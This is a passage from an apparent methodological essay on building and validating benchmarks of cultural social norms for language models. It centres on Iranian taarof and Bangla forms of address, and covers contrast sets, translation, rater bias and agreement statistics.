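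Initiation is probably the hardest of these to detect, because the friend's plain "yes" gives no clue that a ritual is under way, as a formulaic invitation would. That may help explain why the models did especially badly on requests. Each scenario still requires only one reply, so the stages come from different conversations. A model that refuses correctly in one scene may still fail to stop refusing at the right point.

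### Why the setting is not enough

Labeling a scene "formal" or "casual" describes only part of what an Iranian would notice in it. Hymes grouped the circumstances that shape speech under eight headings, whose initials spell SPEAKING. The headings apply to the taxi scene as follows:

| Heading | In the taxi scene |
|---|---|
| Setting and scene | A taxi in Iran, at the end of the ride |
| Participants | A driver and a passenger who are strangers |
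| Ends | The driver wants to be gracious, and the passenger wants to be considerate |
| Act sequence | The first offer, before any refusal |
| Key | Friendly |
| Instrumentalities | Spoken Persian |
| Norms | The passenger should pay although the driver has waived the fare |
| Genre | A ritual exchange of courtesies |

Sijan and colleagues used part of this scheme to plan their questions about the Bangla forms of "you". They varied the setting (five kinds), the relative age of the speakers (three), their genders (four), the key (four) and the purpose of the remark (four). These make 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 960 combinations, more than the 590 questions in that part of the test. Many combinations would also be absurd, such as a small child angrily giving orders to a hospital doctor. Covering every combination is therefore impractical, but builders can still cover all combinations of the few features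 that matter most.

Setting, status and closeness belong in that group because they tend to occur together. If every office scene has a boss and a subordinate, and every home scene has two friends, a model that fails in the office may have misjudged the formality, the rank or the distance between the speakers. Factors easily overlap like this. In the Bangla examples from offices, a hospital and a school, the older person also holds the higher position whenever the speakers differ in age. The scene with the teenager and the elderly cobbler is more informative because the older person has the lower standing. A scene with a boss and an employee who were at school together would similarly separate closeness from rank.

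Crossing relationships with settings can also show when a model overuses one form of address. Most of the twelve models that Sijan and colleagues tested were too formal much more often than too familiar, and several often fell back on *apni*, the most respectful form. Inappropriate choices were concentrated in informal settings and in scenes where an older person addressed a younger one. A test with only scenes of young people addressing their elders in offices would have missed this, because *apni* is usually right in those scenes.

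### Coffee from the boss, tea for the chief executive

TaarofBench gives an example of each of its two kinds of scenario. In one, a boss offers an employee coffee, and the employee should decline at first. In the other, an employee offers the chief executive traditional tea, and the chief executive should accept.

The pair shows that the right answer to an offer can vary, but not why. The person offering ranks higher in the first scene and lower in the second. The second scene also takes place after a meeting, has drinks for the whole group, involves something the employee brought specially, and connects the drink with the employee's culture. Any one of these five differences could make acceptance right, or several could be needed together.

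In another TaarofBench scenario, a board member offers a chief executive water during a break in a meeting, and the chief executive should decline at first. A meeting and a senior recipient are therefore not enough to make acceptance right. An offer to a group is not enough either, because a child should decline at first when an elderly man on his porch asks whether anyone would like strawberries. But a student should taste a cooking instructor's new cake, even though the instructor has higher standing. These cases suggest that it matters whether the person offering has a stake in having something tried. The effect of rank remains unclear, because a board member is not a chief executive's subordinate.

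A contrast set is a cleaner way to find out. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed this method for testing language models in 2020. The test writer makes small changes to an existing item, usually ones that change the correct answer. The table below applies the method to the coffee scene. Only the first response comes from TaarofBench. The others are hypotheses that Iranian raters would have to confirm or reject.

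| Change to the coffee scene | Proposed response | Reason for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Decline at first | TaarofBench's own expectation |
| The employee pours and offers the boss some | Decline at first | The chief executive and the water |
| A meeting has just ended | Decline at first | The chief executive and the water |
| The boss offers coffee to everyone in the room | Decline at first | The child and the strawberries |
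| The boss has brought a new coffee in for the employee to try | Accept | The student and the cake |
| The coffee is a tradition in the boss's own culture | Accept | Refusal might slight the culture |
| The boss and the employee are old school friends | Unclear | Closeness may make the ritual unnecessary |
| The employee has already declined twice | Accept | The guest and the chocolate |

Each row except the last two changes one of the five differences between the original scenes. The last two test closeness and the number of offers, which are the same across those scenes.

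Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on two features together, such as NormBank's norm against a waiter drinking soda on duty. Testing every combination of five features would take 2⁵ = 32 scenarios. Starting from the tea scene as well, and changing its features back one at a time, takes only 12 scenarios in all. If the special drink alone makes acceptance right in the coffee scene, and an ordinary drink alone makes refusal right in the tea scene, there is good evidence that the drink matters most. If no single change has any effect, the answer probably depends on a combination.

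Some features of a scenario are hard to vary separately. When an employee pours coffee for a boss, the offer can become a form of service, so changing their relative rank also changes what the offer means. Raters should therefore explain their choices.

Contrast sets also make it harder for a model to succeed by spotting a single word. The paper includes three direct-expected scenarios, and in two of them the speaker calls the thing on offer "special". These are too few examples to prove a pattern, but a model could learn to accept anything described as special. That shortcut would fail if the word also appeared in scenes that call for refusal.

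In TaarofBench, Gohari Sadr and colleagues included 110 pairs of scenarios that differ only in gender, such as a woman or a man inviting a neighbour to dinner, with the same expectation for both. GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. If one word that is irrelevant to the norm can make this much difference, it is hard to tell which difference a model responded to when two scenes differ in five respects.

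### Starting from the behaviour

The coffee table scenario contains only the features that its writer thought of. To get more from other people, Ziems and colleagues fixed a setting and a behaviour, then asked annotators for circumstances in which that behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For spitting at a dentist's office, one answer was that it is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is checking in, which does not rule it out for a patient in the chair. Annotators built their answers from menus of roles, personal attributes and features of the place, and could add their own conditions.

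The method is good at finding circumstances that people overlook. For example, NormBank includes a doctor who asks about a patient's sex life at a routine check-up, although an earlier AI system, Delphi, judged asking someone personal questions about their sex life inappropriate. For taarof, researchers could fix the behaviour "accepts the first offer of tea" and ask Iranians when it would be fine and when it would be rude. People might mention a sister's kitchen, a hospital bed or a host who is about to leave. These answers would also help researchers write direct-expected scenarios, which the published references largely neglect.

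NormBank's circumstances are lists of conditions, however, so someone still has to turn them into scenes with a line of dialogue. Two circumstances can also differ in more than one respect. The researchers paid a bonus for each added condition, which encouraged detail but may have added conditions that make no difference. Asking for circumstances is therefore most useful as a first step, before a contrast set tests the suggested features one by one.

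### Variants written by GPT-4

GPT-4 wrote two variants of each original TaarofBench scenario. The prompt allowed it to change the roles, place, background and dialogue, as long as the topic and type of setting stayed the same and the expectation still held. Five native Persian speakers reviewed both the variants and the originals.

In one original, two friends have finished a restaurant meal and the woman says, "You are my guest this time, so I'll pay." GPT-4 moved the scene to a cinema, made the friend a roommate and had the woman offer to buy popcorn because the roommate paid last time. Gohari Sadr and colleagues call such changes surface-level, but popcorn costs less than dinner, roommates often share expenses, and the woman now appeals to fairness more than hospitality. Iranians may well expect the other person to insist on paying in both scenes, but whether they do in the cinema is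 a new question about Iranian custom, and GPT-4 was the first to answer it. None of the five models tested on TaarofBench, including the later GPT-4o, responded as expected in more than 42% of the scenarios that called for the ritual. Keeping to a stated norm is easier than applying an unstated one, but these scores are still poor for a family of models used to decide whether a custom carries over to a new scene.

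Another scenario in the paper is set at a university in Iran, where a professor has invited all the students home for Thanksgiving dinner, a North American holiday that Iranians don't ordinarily celebrate. The paper doesn't state whether a person or GPT-4 wrote this scenario, but the error is typical of a model trained on far more text about American universities than Iranian ones. It also makes a wrong answer hard to interpret, because the tested model may not have learned what an Iranian student should say, or it may have treated the dinner as an American occasion with American manners. A dinner for Yalda, the Iranian celebration of the longest night of the year, would avoid the problem.

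The student in this scene is also on a zero-carb diet. So are a person who wants to borrow a guitar and a grandson whose grandfather asks his opinion about a holiday, though the diet is irrelevant in those two scenes. The repeated sentence may be only an error in the paper's table, but if it is in the test itself, it could lead a model to discuss food when the norm concerns borrowing or deference to elders.

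It would be safer for native writers to decide which details affect the expected response and to change those themselves. The model could then vary only the details the writers had marked as harmless, such as the film or the snack. Even good variants add less evidence than new scenarios do, because the variants share the same underlying situation.

### Translating, adapting and writing afresh

The TaarofBench scenarios are in English, and the researchers translated them into Persian for a separate comparison. English is convenient for testing many models, but it loses the set phrases by which Iranians recognise taarof. A real driver would probably say *ghābel nadāre*, a stock courtesy meaning roughly "it is not worthy of you", whereas "Be my guest this time" sounds like an ordinary offer. All five models did better on ritual-expected scenarios in Persian, by 11 to 33 percentage points. The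 set phrases may account for some of that gain, though the use of Persian alone could also have made the models more likely to apply Iranian customs.

Translation causes more trouble when it moves a scene from one culture to another. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) adapts two English test sets into 405 Slovene questions. They are about what a speaker implies, not about social norms, but the problems are similar. In one English question, a mother says her son's new girlfriend is "100% polyester", meaning she isn't natural. In the Slovene version, the mother says the girlfriend is playing blind mice, a children's game, to suggest she is pretending.

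A joke about a French mime needed a new plot in Slovene. The English punchline, that he "went quietly", describes both his death and his profession, but the Slovene word for "quietly" doesn't have both senses. The translators replaced the mime with two circus clowns who were dismissed on suspicion of theft and left "without a circus", a Slovene expression for leaving without a fuss.

Errors also carried over from one translation to the next. Some of the English questions were themselves translated from Korean, and a few were so unclear that the Slovene team had to consult other language versions to understand them. Students translated and revised the questions over several rounds before two expert linguists reviewed them. Brglez and Vintar warn that the Slovene questions still overlap heavily with the originals, so a model may be able to answer by relying on English. They recommend building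 such tests from native material.

*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) uses both adapted and native material to test implied meaning, with 943 items each in English and Chinese. For the short purpose-written items, three language models independently adapted the English text, replacing names and idioms where necessary. Annotators scored the versions, chose the best and revised it. They dropped five jokes whose puns would not work in Chinese, which illustrates how adaptation tends to remove the material most specific to one language. Another 60 items in each language use native dialogue from the American comedy *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese comedy *My Own Swordsman*.

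These results provide a rough check on whether adaptation changed the difficulty of the items. On the three kinds of implied meaning that appear in both groups, the eight models averaged about 15 percentage points lower on the television dialogue than on the purpose-written items in English, and about 13 points lower in Chinese. Only the Chinese purpose-written items had been adapted. If adaptation had made them much easier or harder, the two gaps should have differed more. The check could still miss a moderate effect, because each language had 60 television items, all from a single series.

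Success in adapting tests of implied meaning doesn't fully carry over to tests of norms. Someone adapting the polyester joke knows what the mother means and looks for another way to express it, so the correct answer stays the same. In a test of norms, the correct answer may differ between the two cultures. Someone could move the taxi scene to Stockholm, translate every word faithfully, replace the driver's name and still have the wrong expected response. The expected response can stay the same when the scene is translated from English into Persian, because it is still set in Iran, but moving it to another country requires new labels from people who live there.

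Having native writers create the scenarios avoids these difficulties. For *PerCul*, Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) developed stories about Persian culture with native annotators, partly so that models could not use translation as a shortcut. But with this approach, researchers can no longer compare two countries item by item. Sometimes writers from different cultures independently write about the same situation. In a BanglaSocialBench item about colleagues finishing a meal, the option that best fits the script is to grab the bill and insist on paying. In TaarofBench, friends in an Iranian restaurant are expected to do much the same. Researchers could look for such overlaps and compare the two communities on scenarios that each wrote for itself.

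## Checking scenarios and labels with human raters

One writer or a language model first assigns each label, so test builders ask other people to check it. In a review, raters see the taxi scene with its expected response and approve or correct that response. In blind labelling, they see the scene and the available labels, but not the label already chosen. Raters can also play the passenger and write a reply, which the builders compare with the expected response.

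Reviewers can catch wrong labels, garbled sentences and customs from the wrong country. Blind labelling shows whether people who know the custom arrive at the same label independently. Having them answer the scenario shows whether they give the expected response without being told that a norm is involved, which is also the model's task. An Iranian rater might approve the label for the popcorn scene but, when playing the friend, still let the other person pay.

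### Why reviewers tend to agree

People who see a proposed answer tend to accept it if it looks plausible. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 online workers, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. When people worked unaided on 200 excerpts about Covid-19 in New York, their majority labels overlapped 40% with GPT-4's suggestions. When people saw the suggestions first, the overlap was 81% to 87%. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

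The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels people chose after seeing its suggestions. If a model drafts the labels for a norm test and people only review them, that model may score well partly because the reviewers deferred to it.

High agreement among reviewers is also weak evidence, because they have all seen the same proposal. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites a 1993 study by Mitchell Marcus and colleagues, in which people who corrected a program's grammatical tags agreed more than people who tagged the text from scratch. Experts are also drawn towards an initial suggestion, though less strongly than other people.

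In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the miscopied figures and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A wrong social label resembles this last kind because nothing in the text shows that it is wrong, though Iranians reviewing their own customs know the rules better than these participants did. Everyone in the experiment also saw a suggested figure, so it doesn't show how many errors people would have made without one.

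Showing raters suggested labels can also help. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggestions were more accurate and agreed more with each other, and they still corrected many of the suggestions. This is encouraging for tasks where most suggestions are right and raters can recognise the wrong ones. The builders of a norm test often can't assume that most suggestions are right, because that is what they are asking raters to check.

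Reviewing the text is worthwhile in any case. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three raters examine samples from 12 Icelandic test sets. In two sets that nobody had checked after machine translation, fewer than 10% of the sampled items were valid. A model-generated set that people had corrected was much better. In another set, supposedly translated only by humans, the correct answer to one question was the country Turkey, but it had been translated as the bird.

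For the Iranian Social Norms set, Saffari and colleagues had three native speakers label each item blind but only review its wording, place and personal details. This division is sensible because a suggested label can sway a rater's judgement, while reviewers can correct an awkward sentence directly.

Builders who can only run a review can still measure how well it works. They could reverse the expected response in a few scenarios and count how many reversals the reviewers catch, much as Beck and colleagues did with emissions figures. They could also have other people label a random sample without seeing the proposed labels. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), 11 annotators did this for 1,000 objects from each of several image sets, which let the researchers estimate how much proposed labels had biased earlier raters.

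### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters chose the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose that two raters label 100 scenarios:

| | Rater B: ritual-expected | Rater B: direct-expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: ritual-expected | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: direct-expected | 4 | 2 | 6 |
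| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 scenarios, or 92%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, compares this figure with the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.92. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Both raters chose "ritual-expected" 94% of the time and "direct-expected" 6% of the time, so *P*ₑ = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

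The low kappa reflects a real problem in this example. The raters agreed on only two of the ten scenarios that at least one of them called direct-expected. The same eight disagreements would give a kappa of 0.84 in a set split evenly between the labels, and about 0.81 in one with TaarofBench's 70–30 mix. Kappas from sets with different mixes are therefore hard to compare, so builders should also publish the full table of raters' choices.

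Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each item, researchers calculate the share of rater pairs that agree. With three raters, the share is 1 if all choose the same label, 1/3 if only two do, since one of the three pairs agrees, and 0 if all three differ. The average over all items is *P*ₒ. To get *P*ₑ, researchers square each label's share of all the ratings and add the squares. The formula for kappa is otherwise the same.

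A low agreement coefficient can be misleading. Ingimundarson and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, of only 0.22 on HellaSwag-IS, a machine-translated Icelandic set. But the raters agreed that none of the 250 sampled items were valid, and disagreed only about whether each was flawed or severely flawed.

### Agreement in the Iranian and Bangladeshi sets

The three raters of the Iranian set reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56, which Saffari and colleagues describe as moderate. If the raters used each label about as often as it appears in the final set, chance agreement would be 36%. The kappa would then mean that pairs of raters agreed on about 72% of the items on average.

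Agreement was 76% on Taboo, 58% on Expected and 38% on Normal. Saffari and colleagues do not define these percentages. They may be kappas for each label, because their weighted average equals the overall figure of 0.56. More than half of the disagreements were between Expected and Normal.

The majority vote decided each final label, so an item can be labeled "Normal" when two raters chose "Normal" and the third chose "Expected". A model that answers "Expected" is then marked just as wrong as one that answers "Taboo", even though one rater also chose "Expected". Builders also need a rule for items where all three raters choose different labels and there is no majority.

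Two people independently labelled each item in BanglaSocialBench. Sijan and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 overall. On the pronoun questions, kappa for the primary form ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five settings and averaged about 0.70. It rose to 0.77 when they also counted second acceptable forms, as one would expect if some apparent disagreements were between two acceptable pronouns.

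Sijan and colleagues pooled all the answers to calculate the overall kappa of 0.82. The kappas for the separate parts average about 0.77, weighted by the number of questions. Pooling different kinds of questions spreads the answers over more labels, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and so raises kappa. The separate figures are more informative. Raters agreed least about pronouns in everyday social encounters (0.64), such as the boy's remark to the cobbler, and much more about social customs (0.84), though agreement on customs was probably easier because some of the wrong options are absurd.

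The raters also appear to have been among the six people who wrote the items. If so, the figures partly measure how consistently a small team applied customs its members had already discussed, and two outside raters might have agreed less.

When the two raters disagreed, they discussed the item, and senior annotators then settled the label. The team excluded about 13% of the original drafts that were still ambiguous or had too little basis in the culture. If researchers calculate kappa only on the items left after such a cut, it will be higher because the hardest cases are gone. A report should therefore give kappa for all the drafts as well as for the final set.

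### Sensible but not correct

Ziems and colleagues checked the quality of NormBank by having other people evaluate a sample of the finished entries. They did not use rater agreement as their main measure because two good annotators could invent entirely different circumstances for the same behaviour. The evaluators judged 82.5% of the sampled entries sensible, but only 55% correct by majority vote.

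"Sensible" means only that the conditions in an entry can all hold at once. A waiter can be actively working at night in an empty restaurant, so that entry is sensible whatever its label. "Correct" means that the label fits those conditions. Anyone turning NormBank entries into test items should therefore rely on the 55% figure and have people check each entry first.

Some correct entries failed the vote. One annotator, probably someone who knew the Cambodian New Year, marked honouring one's ancestors on that day as normal for Cambodians. Another, who did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected. The evaluators also judged 61% of GPT-3's entries correct, compared with 55% of those written by people. Ziems and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's entries were more conventional. A vote among people with no special knowledge favours familiar situations, but a cultural test is supposed to include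 unfamiliar ones.

### The TaarofBench review

The five native speakers who reviewed TaarofBench had backgrounds in language technology, linguistics and the social sciences. They saw each scenario together with its expected response. Gohari Sadr and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers agreed on the labels or how many they changed.

The review was a useful safeguard, especially for the 300 variants that GPT-4 wrote, but we can't conclude from it that five Iranians would have chosen the same labels independently. It also missed at least one cultural error, the Iranian professor's Thanksgiving dinner. A separate study, in which people answered scenarios themselves, provides stronger evidence for the labels.

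### How people answered the scenarios

Gohari Sadr and colleagues recruited 33 participants: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers and 11 non-Iranians. Heritage speakers learn a language at home, usually while growing up in a country where most people speak another. Participants responded to 30 scenarios, chosen to keep roughly the same mix of topics and the same balance between ritual-expected and direct-expected scenarios as the full set. They did not know the specific purpose of the study, which made them less likely to perform taarof just because they thought the researchers wanted it.

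| Group | Ritual-expected | Direct-expected |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

All six percentages are consistent with a split of 20 ritual-expected and 10 direct-expected scenarios. If that was the split, the average native speaker met the expectation in about 16 of the 20 ritual-expected scenarios, the average heritage speaker in 12, and the average non-Iranian in between 8 and 9.

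This ordering is good evidence that the ritual-expected scenarios measure something people learn from Iranian life. If they measured only general courtesy, the three groups should have scored about the same. Native speakers led non-Iranians by almost 40 percentage points on the ritual-expected scenarios, but by only 9 on the direct-expected ones, where accepting a gift or tasting a cake is also polite in many other countries.

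The non-Iranian score is harder to interpret than the ordering because some participants avoided the expected response when it would have felt rude or insincere to them. In one scenario, the participant has invited a friend home, the friend offers to host instead, and the participant is expected to insist on the original invitation. One person accepted the friend's offer to avoid seeming rude, but might have answered differently if asked what an Iranian would say.

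Other people reached the expected response for unrelated reasons. In the restaurant scene where a woman offers to pay, one non-Iranian wrote, "As a gentleman, I will not allow a woman to pay for me." This participant would presumably have let a man pay. The 42.3% therefore includes some replies that show no knowledge of taarof, and some of the failures come from people following their own manners.

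The best model met 41.7% of the expectations in ritual-expected scenarios, about the same share as the non-Iranian participants did. But the model answered all of these scenarios, while the participants apparently answered only 20, which may have been easier or harder than average. For a fair comparison, researchers would score the models on the same 20.

### Why 81.8% is not a ceiling

Gohari Sadr and colleagues use the average score of 11 native speakers as the human ceiling, so some of those speakers scored above it unless they all scored the same. A native speaker can also fail a scenario by rushing, by giving an unusual but acceptable reply, or because whoever judged the reply made a mistake.

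Brglez and Vintar collected answers from 57 people for their Slovene test of implied meaning, with at least six answers for each of 300 questions. Individuals averaged 84%. On remarks meant literally, people averaged 93% and the open model Llama 3.3 scored 98%. This difference shows only that the model made fewer slips on easy questions, not that it understands Slovene better than Slovenes do.

A model can also beat the average by learning the test's own conventions. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on TaarofBench scenarios with approved replies. On the training scenarios where the ritual was expected, the model then met 93.5% of the expectations, well above the native speakers. It scored 59.0% on scenarios of the same kind that it had not seen.

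There may also be labels that most native speakers would not follow. Gohari Sadr and colleagues report 88.48% agreement within the native group but do not define agreement. It could be the share of replies that had the same result, pass or fail, as most of the group had on that scenario. With 11 people and 30 scenarios, that would be 292 of 330 replies. The two native scores in the table imply that only 280 replies passed, so under that definition most of the group failed at least one scenario.

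If most native speakers had passed every scenario, matching the majority would have been the same as passing, and both counts would be 280. The extra 12 replies must therefore come from scenarios that most native speakers failed. There must be at least two of these, because the difference between failures and passes among 11 people is always odd, and 12 is even. There must also be at least two if the figure is instead the share of pairs of native speakers who had the same result.

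This depends on a guess about the definition, but researchers could settle the question by publishing each scenario's pass rate. If 10 of 11 native speakers pass a scenario, its label is well supported, but if only 3 pass, the scenario should be reviewed again, even if five reviewers approved it.

### How many raters are enough

Using three raters is common because it is cheap and prevents ties on questions with two answers. It works well when nearly everyone in a community agrees. When opinion is more divided, two or more of the three raters will often hold the community's minority view by chance.

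Suppose that 70% of a community thinks the friend in the popcorn scene should insist on paying, and that builders pick three raters from it at random. A majority supports insisting if all three favour it, with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two do, with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The total is 0.784. In general, for an odd number of raters *n* and a share *p* of the community, the probability is

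*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters out of *n*.

| Share of the community that holds the view | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.99 | More than 0.99 |

Among scenarios that divide the community 70–30, about 22 in every 100 would get the minority's label with three raters, and about 8 would with 11 raters. Where the community is almost evenly divided, the majority vote of even 11 raters is little better than a coin toss, and a single correct label would be misleading anyway.

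Using two raters and a third person to settle disagreements, roughly as BanglaSocialBench did, can also miss problems. If 70% of the community holds a view, two random raters will disagree 42% of the time, and the third person will review the item. But 9% of the time both raters will hold the minority view, and the item won't be reviewed.

Builders can save money by starting with three or five raters and adding more for the scenarios on which those raters disagree. Estimating how divided a community is takes many more raters. If 70% of a community holds a view, the share among 11 raters from that community will typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points, and the share among 100 raters by less than 5.

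These calculations assume that the raters are a random sample of the community and judge independently. If all 11 are graduate students from Tehran, adding more of them gives a better estimate of what such students think, but the sample still leaves out older people.

### What to do with disputed items

Dropping the scenarios on which raters disagree makes the score easier to defend. If every rater thinks the taxi passenger should insist on paying, a model that accepts the free ride has clearly broken the norm. But if four of 11 raters would accept the popcorn, it's unfair to treat a model that accepts it as simply wrong.

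But a test without disputed scenarios leaves out customs that are changing or that differ between generations. The remaining scenarios are probably also easier for models, because people are more likely to have written consistently about customs they agree on. Sijan and colleagues revised or removed culturally contentious items as well as unclear ones, so a high score on their test is weak evidence of how a model handles questions that divide Bangladeshis.

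A strict agreement rule doesn't reliably remove disputed items either. If 70% of a community holds a view, three random raters will be unanimous 37% of the time. The choice of rule can also greatly change the results. When Schroeder and colleagues required all five unaided annotators to choose a theme, instead of three, the overlap with GPT-4's suggestions fell from 40% to 8%.

Ziems and colleagues kept annotators' disagreements in NormBank and released surveys of the annotators' political leanings and moral views so that other researchers could try to explain the disagreements. This preserves more information but also leaves errors in the data. An annotator who misread the instructions and one who knows a Cambodian custom can both end up in the minority, and a political survey may not help researchers tell them apart.

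It is better to ask the raters why they disagreed before deciding what to do about it. If some imagined old friends in the popcorn scene and others imagined new roommates, the writer should specify the relationship and have people label the scene again. If one rater overlooked that the friend had paid last time, the builders can correct that label. If everyone understood the scene and they still disagree, the builders should keep the disagreement because it reflects how people differ about the custom itself.

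Test builders should record the votes raters cast before any discussion, because a junior rater may give way to a senior one. A scenario with seven votes for insisting and four for accepting can then stay in the published set with its vote counts, but not count toward the main score. Researchers can use it to check whether a model treats both replies as acceptable, and later builders can show it to new raters to see whether the custom has changed.

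## Whose judgement the labels record

Recruiting more raters improves a test only if they belong to the reference community, the group whose judgement the builders want the labels to record, such as adults who live in Iran today. Few builders can draw raters from such a group at random. Most recruit colleagues, students or online workers, who tend to have a lot in common.

### How similar raters raise agreement

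Suppose half of a community is older and half is younger. In the popcorn scene, 90% of the older people think the friend should insist on paying, but only 50% of the younger people do.

| Where two raters come from | Share in favour of insisting | Chance that the two agree |
|---|---|---|
| The older half | 90% | 82% |
| The younger half | 50% | 50% |
| The whole community | 70% | 58% |

Builders who recruit only older people will report much better agreement than builders who recruit from everyone, although their labels leave out half the community. Kappa can't reveal the omission, because it accounts for how often raters used each label but not for who the raters are.

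Something similar happened when people answered TaarofBench scenarios. Gohari Sadr and colleagues report that non-Iranian participants agreed with one another 76% of the time, as often as heritage speakers did, but met far fewer of the expectations in ritual-expected scenarios. The agreement figures also cover direct-expected scenarios, where every group did well, so they may not describe taarof alone. Even so, people who know less about a custom can agree with each other as often as people who know more.

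### The people behind the labels

Saffari and colleagues describe the three people who labelled the Iranian Social Norms set as two men and one woman, all Muslim and all raised in Iran. That is a reasonable group to judge norms that don't depend on gender, such as those about filming a road accident. But 161 of the 1,699 entries specify the gender of the person acting. For example, the set labels singing loudly and dancing in a bazaar as normal for men and taboo for women. A majority vote decided every label, so the two men could outvote the woman on what women may do.

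Another 158 entries specify religion. The raters agreed most about taboos, which Saffari and colleagues interpret as clear consensus on cultural and religious boundaries. But all three raters were Muslim, and an Armenian Christian from Isfahan or a secular student from Tehran might have disagreed. Only seven entries mention ethnicity, although Iran has large Azerbaijani, Kurdish, Arab and Baluch populations.

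The raters also decided whether each norm was specific to Iran, meaning its label would change elsewhere, and marked 44% of the norms as specific. Growing up in Iran qualifies someone to say what Iranians expect at a wedding, but not whether a father's consent is expected in Egypt or Pakistan.

NormBank has the opposite problem, because it includes norms from countries where its raters did not live. Ziems and colleagues recruited experienced, English-speaking crowd workers in the United States in 2022. The workers could add a country as one of the conditions in an entry, and the researchers treated it as a stand-in for regional culture. An entry about Cambodia therefore records what people in the United States believe about Cambodia. In the disagreement over the Cambodian New Year, recruiting more Americans would mostly have added people who didn't know the custom. Ziems and colleagues recommend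 letting the people a norm affects check it, which here would mean asking Cambodians.

Sijan and colleagues took more account of religion when they built BanglaSocialBench. Four of their six annotators were Muslim and two were Hindu. Hindus make up about 8% of the country's population, so a random sample of six people would include no Hindus about 60% of the time. Deliberately recruiting two was better than sampling at random for a test that includes Hindu family terms. But only two people labelled each item, and 6 of the 15 possible pairs are two Muslims, so it matters which pair labelled the items about Hindu families.

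Religion affects the correct answer because Bangladeshi Muslims usually call a mother's sister *khala*, while Hindus call her *mashi*. Sijan and colleagues told models to follow Bangladeshi practice and either stated a person's religion or implied it with a name, such as the culturally Hindu Arnab Roy. When models confused the two communities' terms, they mostly used Muslim terms for Hindus. This imbalance was statistically significant for eleven of the twelve models, though each model made only 24 to 65 such errors. A test with a single "Bangladeshi" answer based on the majority would have counted the Muslim terms as correct for Hindus.

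Some items may make this confusion look worse than it is. In one, the model has to choose what Pranab Roy, whose name is also Hindu, calls his mother's mother. The options are *thakurma*, *dadi*, *jethi* and *nani*, but not *dida* or *didima*, the usual Hindu terms. *Thakurma* is a Hindu term but ordinarily means the father's mother, while *nani* means the mother's mother but is the usual Muslim term. A model that chooses *nani* may have ignored Roy's religion, or it may have chosen the term because it means the mother's mother.

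The builders also chose Standard Colloquial Bangla over regional varieties, because people from different regions use it with one another and in schools and the media. Regional varieties such as Sylheti, Chittagonian and Rangpuri have their own conventions of address, which would need separate guidelines and expert raters. Sijan and colleagues acknowledge that their test may penalise a model for a form that is correct in one of these regions. Some questions make the standard clear by specifying an urban setting in Bangladesh, but others mention only "Bangladeshi culture", which also covers rural areas of regions such as Sylhet.

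Five of the 30 types of taarof in TaarofBench come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide to national customs. Some are advice for visitors, such as to expect long goodbyes and to insist firmly when they are full. The rule that an employee should at first decline the boss's coffee also comes from this guide. The native speakers' review gives that rule some Iranian support, but a guide for travellers tends to include what surprises foreigners and leave out what Iranians disagree about. NormAd-ETI also takes its rules from the Cultural Atlas, so finding the same Iranian custom in both tests does not independently confirm it.

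### Taarof by age, gender and emigration

Iranians differ in how they use and view taarof. In Elham Pourmohammadi's master's thesis, *The Use of "Taarof"* (University of Saskatchewan, 2018), 60 Persian speakers living in Iran completed a questionnaire and acted out two conversations, one about buying a watch and one about compliments. Fifteen men and 15 women were in their twenties, and 15 men and 15 women were aged 40 to 59. The older participants used significantly more taarof expressions, although the younger ones used one expression more often. The younger participants also viewed the custom more negatively.

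Women also viewed taarof more negatively than men did, but used it about as much overall, and only three expressions differed by gender. Men and women might therefore give the same label when asked what people do, but different labels when asked what they approve of. Makarova and Pourmohammadi likewise concluded that researchers should take gender into account when studying both use and attitudes.

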